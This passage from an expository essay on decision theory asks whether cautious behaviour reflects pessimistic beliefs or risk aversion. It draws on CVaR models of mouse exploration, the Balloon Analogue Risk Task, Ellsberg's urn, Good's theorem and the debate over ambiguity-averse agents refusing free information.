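A more pessimistic belief can explain the score of any one action under CVaR, but different actions may need different beliefs. Suppose one bet pays $0.1+\mu$, another pays $0.1-\mu$, and refusing both pays 0. The agent believes that $\mu\sim N(0,1)$ and scores each option by its 5% CVaR. Each bet scores −1.96, so the agent refuses both. CVaR's reweighting of the belief puts more weight on low values of $\mu$ for the first bet and on high values for the second.

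No single prior can explain this refusal. The expected values of the two bets always add up to 0.2, so a risk-neutral agent with any prior would value at least one of them at 0.1 or more and take it.

The conflict disappears if the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the bets and applies the penalty to expected reward in each model. The coin toss then has an expected reward of 0.1 whatever $\mu$ is, so it scores 0.1 and the agent accepts it. A single belief with a mean of 0 for $\mu$ explains this choice. More generally, when an agent can randomise freely over its options, a single worst-case belief often explains its choice from a particular menu, though that belief can change when the menu changes.

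The same is true of whole policies. The worst-case prior that determines a policy's CVaR depends on the policy, so two policies can have different worst-case priors even though the agent started with a single prior.

### Mice approaching a new object

Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, tried to separate the two explanations in animals. They used data from an experiment by Akiti and colleagues, who put a new object into an arena that 26 mice already knew. The mice could approach the object or stay away. There was no predator, and the object gave no reward.

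All the mice began with cautious visits, keeping their tails behind them. Shen and Dayan sorted them into three groups by what they did next:

| Group | Mice | Later behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brave | 12 | Switched to confident visits, frequent at first and rarer later |
| Intermediate | 5 | Switched to confident visits and kept up the same rate |
| Timid | 9 | Never switched, and visited less over time |

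In the model, a mouse chooses between staying in a safe "nest" and visiting the object for two, three or four steps. It imagines that a predator might detect it there. A confident visit lets it explore faster but makes escape less likely if a predator does detect it. If $\theta_j$ is the chance of detection at step $j$ for a mouse that has escaped notice so far, the chance of detection by step $\tau$ is

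$$h_\tau=1-\prod_{j=1}^{\tau}(1-\theta_j).$$

The mouse knows that $\theta_1=0$ and has a separate Beta belief about each later $\theta_j$. Every visit without a detection lowers the mouse's estimates. Surviving two steps also makes a four-step visit look safer, so visits get longer as the mouse learns.

The mouse plans with its updated beliefs and a nested CVaR at level $\alpha$. It visits the object for a bonus that runs down while the mouse is near and recovers while it is away. Shen and Dayan used this bonus as a shortcut because calculating the full value of information about possible rewards would have taken too much computation. They fitted nine parameters to each mouse: six for its prior about danger, $\alpha$, the initial bonus and how quickly the bonus recovers.

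The fits reproduced much of the variation between mice. Brave mice generally had a higher $\alpha$, meaning less risk aversion, and a prior under which long visits weren't much more dangerous than short ones. Their priors were also wide, so a few safe visits changed their minds. Timid mice had a lower $\alpha$ and a narrow prior that made long visits look dangerous. Their bonus ran down before they had learned enough to try a longer visit. Under the model, even these mice would eventually approach confidently, because they only collect evidence of safety, but this might take a very long time.

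The data couldn't show whether a mouse was risk-averse or had a pessimistic prior, because a lower $\alpha$ could make up for a more optimistic prior in the fits. Shen and Dayan found that they could set $\alpha=1$ for every mouse, which removes risk aversion, and fit the full range of behaviour equally well by varying the priors alone. With one prior for all the mice, varying $\alpha$ couldn't produce a mouse that moved from cautious two-step visits to confident three-step visits and stopped there, because that requires a specific fear of the fourth step. This comparison favours the prior partly because the prior has six adjustable numbers and risk aversion has one.

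A simplified calculation shows how close the two explanations can be. Suppose each visit either brings one particular danger or is safe. CVaR then multiplies the chance of danger by $1/\alpha$, capping the result at 1. One mouse has a Beta(1, 3) belief about the danger and $\alpha=0.5$, so CVaR doubles its estimate of 0.25 to 0.5. Another is risk-neutral and has a Beta(2, 2) belief, so its estimate is already 0.5.

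| Experience so far | Risk-averse mouse's belief | Danger it acts on | Risk-neutral mouse's belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 safe visits | 12.5% | 25% | 25% |
| 16 safe visits | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 visit, with a detection | 40% | 80% | 60% |

After $n$ safe visits, both mice act as if the danger were $2/(4+n)$. If they decide one visit at a time, they will behave identically as long as every visit is safe. A detection would make them behave differently, but the experiment had no predator.

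In the reviews published with Shen and Dayan's paper, one reviewer noted that the effect of a prior should fade with experience, while risk aversion in evaluating outcomes persists. But the data couldn't distinguish the two. Another reviewer pointed out that the original experiment was so simple that many other models could fit its results. On this view, the beliefs and attitudes in the model are hypotheses about the mice that the experiment hasn't tested.

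Preferences and beliefs are hard to tell apart in practice. A second group of nine mice already knew the object but met it in a new setting. Their fitted $\alpha$ was significantly higher than that of the brave mice in the main experiment. This is surprising if $\alpha$ is a stable trait, because knowing the object should change a mouse's beliefs but not its attitude to risk. But Shen and Dayan couldn't tell whether $\alpha$ really differed, because a safer prior could produce the same behaviour.

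### Pumping up balloons

The Balloon Analogue Risk Task is a common laboratory test of people's attitudes to risk. Players earn a little money each time they pump a virtual balloon. They can stop at any time and keep the money, but if the balloon bursts, they lose what they have earned on it. If players don't know how easily the balloons burst, they face both posterior uncertainty and outcome noise.

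Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024), in *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, simulated players who had five identical balloons and could pump each one up to eight times. Every pump has the same chance $\theta$ of bursting the balloon. The player chooses the number of pumps before each balloon and updates a Beta belief about $\theta$ afterwards.

For a player who knows $\theta$, they first compared nested CVaR with the static CVaR of the earnings from one balloon, which they call precommitted. Suppose $\theta=10\%$, $\alpha=50\%$ and each pump earns 1. For a plan of $n$ pumps, the scores are

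$$\text{nested: } n\,(1-0.2)^n,\qquad \text{precommitted: } n\,\big(1-2(1-0.9^n)\big),$$

as long as the second is positive. The nested score is highest at four or five pumps, which tie, and the precommitted score at three. A risk-neutral player would use all eight. Sui and colleagues found the same order at every $\alpha$ below 1, although nesting is often the more pessimistic choice in other problems. Under the precommitted form, a player who survives a pump has had good luck and must act with a lower $\alpha$ from then on.

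The nested player with $\alpha=50\%$ behaves exactly like a risk-neutral player who is sure that each pump has a 20% chance of bursting the balloon. The number of pumps in this test therefore measures beliefs as well as attitudes to risk.

Sui and colleagues also simulated learning across balloons. They measured an exploration bonus by comparing a vague prior, such as Beta(1, 1), with a confident one with the same mean, such as Beta(30, 30). The bonus depended on both the prior and $\alpha$, so a player's willingness to experiment wouldn't be enough to identify either one. They haven't yet fitted the model to human players, which they describe as a next step.

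### Data that could separate the two

The simplest method is to remove uncertainty about the burst probability. If an experimenter tells players that a balloon has a 10% chance of bursting at each pump, and they believe it, a pessimistic prior no longer has any effect. A player who still stops after four pumps dislikes outcome noise.

Long experience can do the same if some danger remains. A risk-neutral player eventually learns that the chance is 10%, whereas the nested player with $\alpha=50\%$ keeps acting as if it were 20%. This doesn't work in the mouse experiment, where the true danger is zero, so doubling it changes nothing. Shen and Dayan suggest using a series of environments, because it is hard to convince an animal that a single environment will never change. Occasional detections would also help, as the last row of the mouse table shows.

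These tests separate a gloomy prior from CVaR over outcomes, but a penalty on posterior uncertainty alone is harder to detect. Like the influence of a gloomy prior, it fades with experience, so a player with such a penalty would end up using all eight pumps. The penalty can fade more slowly, as $1/\sqrt n$ rather than $1/n$, but an experimenter would need a lot of clean data to tell the two curves apart.

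Researchers can ask people directly what they believe. The QuantEcon lecture describes work by Piazzesi and colleagues, who used surveys of professional forecasters to split the distortion in asset prices into a belief component and a smaller price of risk. This relies on forecasters reporting what they believe and investors sharing those beliefs.

Another test is to offer both sides of the same bet, such as $0.1+\mu$ and $0.1-\mu$. A risk-neutral agent with a pessimistic prior will accept at least one of them, whereas an agent with a strong enough uncertainty penalty will refuse both.

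### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg proposed a test of this kind in 1961. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow".

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first choice implies that black is more likely than red. In the second comparison, yellow wins under both bets, so that choice implies that red is more likely than black.

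A penalty on posterior uncertainty fits both. Suppose the agent thinks that the 80 balls are equally likely to be all red or all yellow, and uses the 25% CVaR over these two models. Each bet pays 10:

| Bet | Expected payoff if all 80 are red | If all 80 are yellow | Average | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Red | 6.67 | 0 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 3.33 | 10 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
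| Red or yellow | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

The agent knows the odds of the first and last bets, so they have no penalty.

Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, as ubiquitous in the real world, and survey the many models economists have built to accommodate it. Some researchers also treat it as a reasonable response to ignorance. For example, *Decision-making under model misspecification* (2026) applies ambiguity aversion to climate policy and considers decision-makers who want to cope rationally with not knowing which model is right.

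Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji supported this position by deriving their smooth model from axioms. Their agent maximises expected utility when it bets on outcomes with known odds and when it bets on which model is true. A further axiom links the two kinds of bet. For each model, the agent finds the sure payment it would consider as good as the action if that model were true. It then ranks the action as it would rank a bet that pays those amounts depending on which model is true. The axioms allow the agent to be more cautious about models than about outcomes, which corresponds to a concave $h$ in the smooth score.

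The main objection is that a bet on red is a compound lottery, with one chance event inside another. In the table, the balls are red with probability one-half, and if they are, the agent draws one with probability two-thirds, so the bet wins with probability one-third. A bet on black has the same probability of winning, so an agent that reduces compound lotteries to their overall probabilities must be indifferent between the two bets. Any penalty that applies to models but not to outcomes breaks this reduction rule, so anyone who thinks rationality requires reduction must reject such a penalty.

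Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, explain Ellsberg's choices as a misapplied habit. In everyday life, a person who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can influence them, so it makes sense to distrust odds one can't check. People may carry this habit into an experiment where nobody is trying to cheat them. On this account the penalty is a belief, because people suspect that the urn holds few balls of whichever colour they bet on. That would explain why the belief changes with the action. It also implies that the caution is a mistake when nobody can rig the urn.

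### Good's theorem

The dispute about rationality is sharper when the agent can learn before it acts. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why people should base decisions on more evidence if probabilities based on less evidence are just as correct. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that if an agent maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, free information never lowers its expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions of this result to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

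Let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of action $j$ if hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and let $E_k$ be the possible results of a free experiment. The part of action $j$'s expected utility that comes from cases with result $k$ is

$$w_{jk}=\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

An agent that acts without looking must choose one action for all results. An agent that looks can choose separately for each one, so

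$$\sum_k\max_j w_{jk}\;\ge\;\max_j\sum_k w_{jk}.$$

The two sides are equal only if some action is best whatever the result. In the running example, learning $\mu$ before choosing raises the expected reward from 0.2 to 0.507.

The proof assumes that the information is free and that looking doesn't change the facts that determine the payoffs. It also relies on expected utility being a sum over results. A penalised agent's score generally isn't such a sum, so the agent may judge an action differently before and after it sees the result. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for them.

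This doesn't mean that penalised agents usually avoid information. In the earlier three-period example, an agent that subtracted half a standard deviation would have paid more than a risk-neutral agent to learn $\mu$ before choosing.

### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use Ellsberg's urn to show how a penalised agent can prefer not to know. Someone has drawn a ball, and the agent has two options:

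- **Not looking.** It chooses now between betting on "black or yellow" and betting on "red or yellow".
- **Looking.** It first learns whether the ball is yellow. If so, it gets 10. If not, it bets 10 on black or on red.

Either way, the agent can end up with the same two bets. Without looking, it chooses "red or yellow", which scores 6.67.

Suppose the agent looks and sees that the ball isn't yellow. That result is certain if all 80 balls are red and has a one-third chance if all are yellow, so the posterior probability of the all-yellow urn falls from 50% to 25%. In the all-yellow urn, a ball that isn't yellow must be black, so a bet on red is worth 0. That urn is the worst quarter of the posterior for a bet on red, so red scores 0. Black wins with probability one-third in the all-red urn and for certain in the all-yellow urn, so it scores 3.33 and the agent bets on black.

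The agent can foresee that looking would leave it with the bet on "black or yellow", which scores 3.33 at the start. It therefore prefers not to look and would pay up to 3.33 to avoid free information. A risk-neutral agent with the same posterior would value both options at 6.67.

The cause is a hedge in the bet on "red or yellow", which has the same odds however the 80 balls divide between the two colours, because fewer red balls means more yellow ones. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, only the bet on red is left, and its odds depend heavily on the unknown mix.

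An agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind can do even worse. Suppose it can have the bet on "black or yellow" for free, or pay 1 for the option of looking. It plans to look and then bet on red, which scores 5.67 at the start, so it pays. If the ball isn't yellow, it switches to black. Whatever the colour of the ball, it ends up with the same bet it could have had for free, and is 1 worse off.

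An agent that forces itself to keep its plan has a different problem. Suppose the agent receives 0 if the ball is yellow, but can raise that to 10 by paying $S$ in advance. If the ball isn't yellow, it chooses between black and red as before. With $S=3$, the best plan is to pay and then bet on red, for a score of 3.67. If $S$ is more than 3.33, the best plan is not to pay and to bet on black. So once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, its choice of colour depends on whether it paid $S$, even though it can't recover the payment and the payment no longer affects which bet is better. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to the sunk-cost errors that economics teachers try to correct.

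Their test of rationality is whether people would still stand by their choices after someone explained the consequences. They expect most people would be embarrassed by these consequences and conclude that Ellsberg's choices were a mistake.

### Replies and their price

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that ambiguity aversion forces a choice among three attractive properties, and that reasonable people can choose differently:

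- The model can represent any attitude to ambiguity.
- The agent considers only what can still happen, and ignores past costs and missed payoffs. The technical name is consequentialism.
- The agent is time consistent, so it carries out its original plan.

An expected-utility agent has the second and third properties, but it can't make Ellsberg's choices. An agent that is free to take any attitude to ambiguity has to give up at least part of the second or third property.

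**Consistent planning.** Siniscalchi prefers to give up the third property. The agent foresees its later choices and picks the best plan that it will actually follow. It then avoids paying 1 for nothing, but still refuses to look at the ball. Siniscalchi attributes this refusal to the value of commitment rather than a dislike of information. Looking would inform the agent but remove its ability to commit to red, which is worth more to it here. If the agent could commit to any plan in advance, free information could never hurt it, because it could commit to ignoring what it learned.

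He separates the two effects with a modified example. Without looking, the agent can bet only on "black or yellow" or on red alone, so its best score is 3.33. If it looks, it can bet on red when the ball isn't yellow and on yellow when it is, which amounts to betting on "red or yellow" and scores 6.67. The information is therefore worth 3.33 if the agent can commit to this plan. Without commitment, the agent switches to black and its score falls back to 3.33, which exactly cancels the value of the information.

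Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the appeal to commitment. They accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes to resist a later urge, but say that people can simply change a way of reasoning that they find inadequate. Siniscalchi answers that these people have already thought it over and kept their preferences, so calling the result embarrassing only expresses the critic's taste. This is a fair answer for a person who really has these preferences, but it gives less support to someone who is choosing a decision rule for another agent and could choose a different one.

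**Restricted updating.** Hanany and Klibanoff give up the second property and let the agent's updating depend on its plan. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's illustration, the agent has a set of priors that put the chance of red anywhere from 0 to two-thirds, and it scores each bet by its worst case over that set. The four bets then have the same scores as in the table. After paying $S=3$, the agent discards every prior that gives red a probability below one-sixth. When it learns that the ball isn't yellow, red and black both have a worst-case chance of one-third, so it is willing to bet on red as planned.

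An agent that hasn't paid keeps all its priors and bets on black. The two agents have the same evidence about the urn but different beliefs, because one of them spent 3. Siniscalchi finds the rule internally coherent but shares some of these misgivings.

**Recursive preferences.** Epstein and Schneider keep the second and third properties and restrict the set of priors. The set must be "rectangular", which means that if the agent takes the probability of some news from one prior and its beliefs after that news from another, the combination must also be in the set.

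Ellsberg's urn doesn't meet this condition when the agent learns whether the ball is yellow. Under one prior in the set, there are no yellow balls, so the ball can't be yellow. Under another, there are no red balls, so a ball that isn't yellow must be black. Combining them produces a prior under which the ball is certainly black, although the agent knows that only a third of the balls are black.

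If the agent adds all such combinations to its set, its plans become consistent and it no longer has a reason to avoid looking. But the worst case for "red or yellow" is now an urn full of black balls, so that bet scores 0 even though it has a known two-thirds chance of winning 10. "Black or yellow" still scores 3.33, which reverses Ellsberg's second choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the theory works only for some patterns of information and has little to offer for the others.

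The nested measures from earlier sections also work backwards, but they don't require a rectangular set. With the 25% CVaR, a nested agent gives a score of 3.33 to looking and 6.67 to not looking. It never changes its plan, but it still gives up some payoff to avoid free information, so nesting prevents plan reversals without restoring Good's theorem.

*Decision-Making under Ambiguity Is Modulated by Visual Framing* lists dynamic consistency as an advantage of multiplier preferences, the economists' name for the exponential score with its entropy penalty. If the agent applies one $\lambda$ to its total payoff $x$, across both models and outcomes, it maximises expected utility with the utility function $-e^{-\lambda x}$. Good's theorem then holds, and the agent keeps its plans. This consistency comes from treating posterior uncertainty and outcome noise alike, so the agent is also indifferent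 between black and red, which both win with probability one-third.

A risk-neutral agent with a more pessimistic prior also doesn't refuse information, reverse its plans or honour sunk costs. If the agent should be cautious because its original prior was too optimistic about unfamiliar actions, changing the prior corrects that directly. But this can't help an agent that suspects its prior could be wrong in either direction, as people do with Ellsberg's urn, because any single prior that makes red less likely makes yellow more likely.
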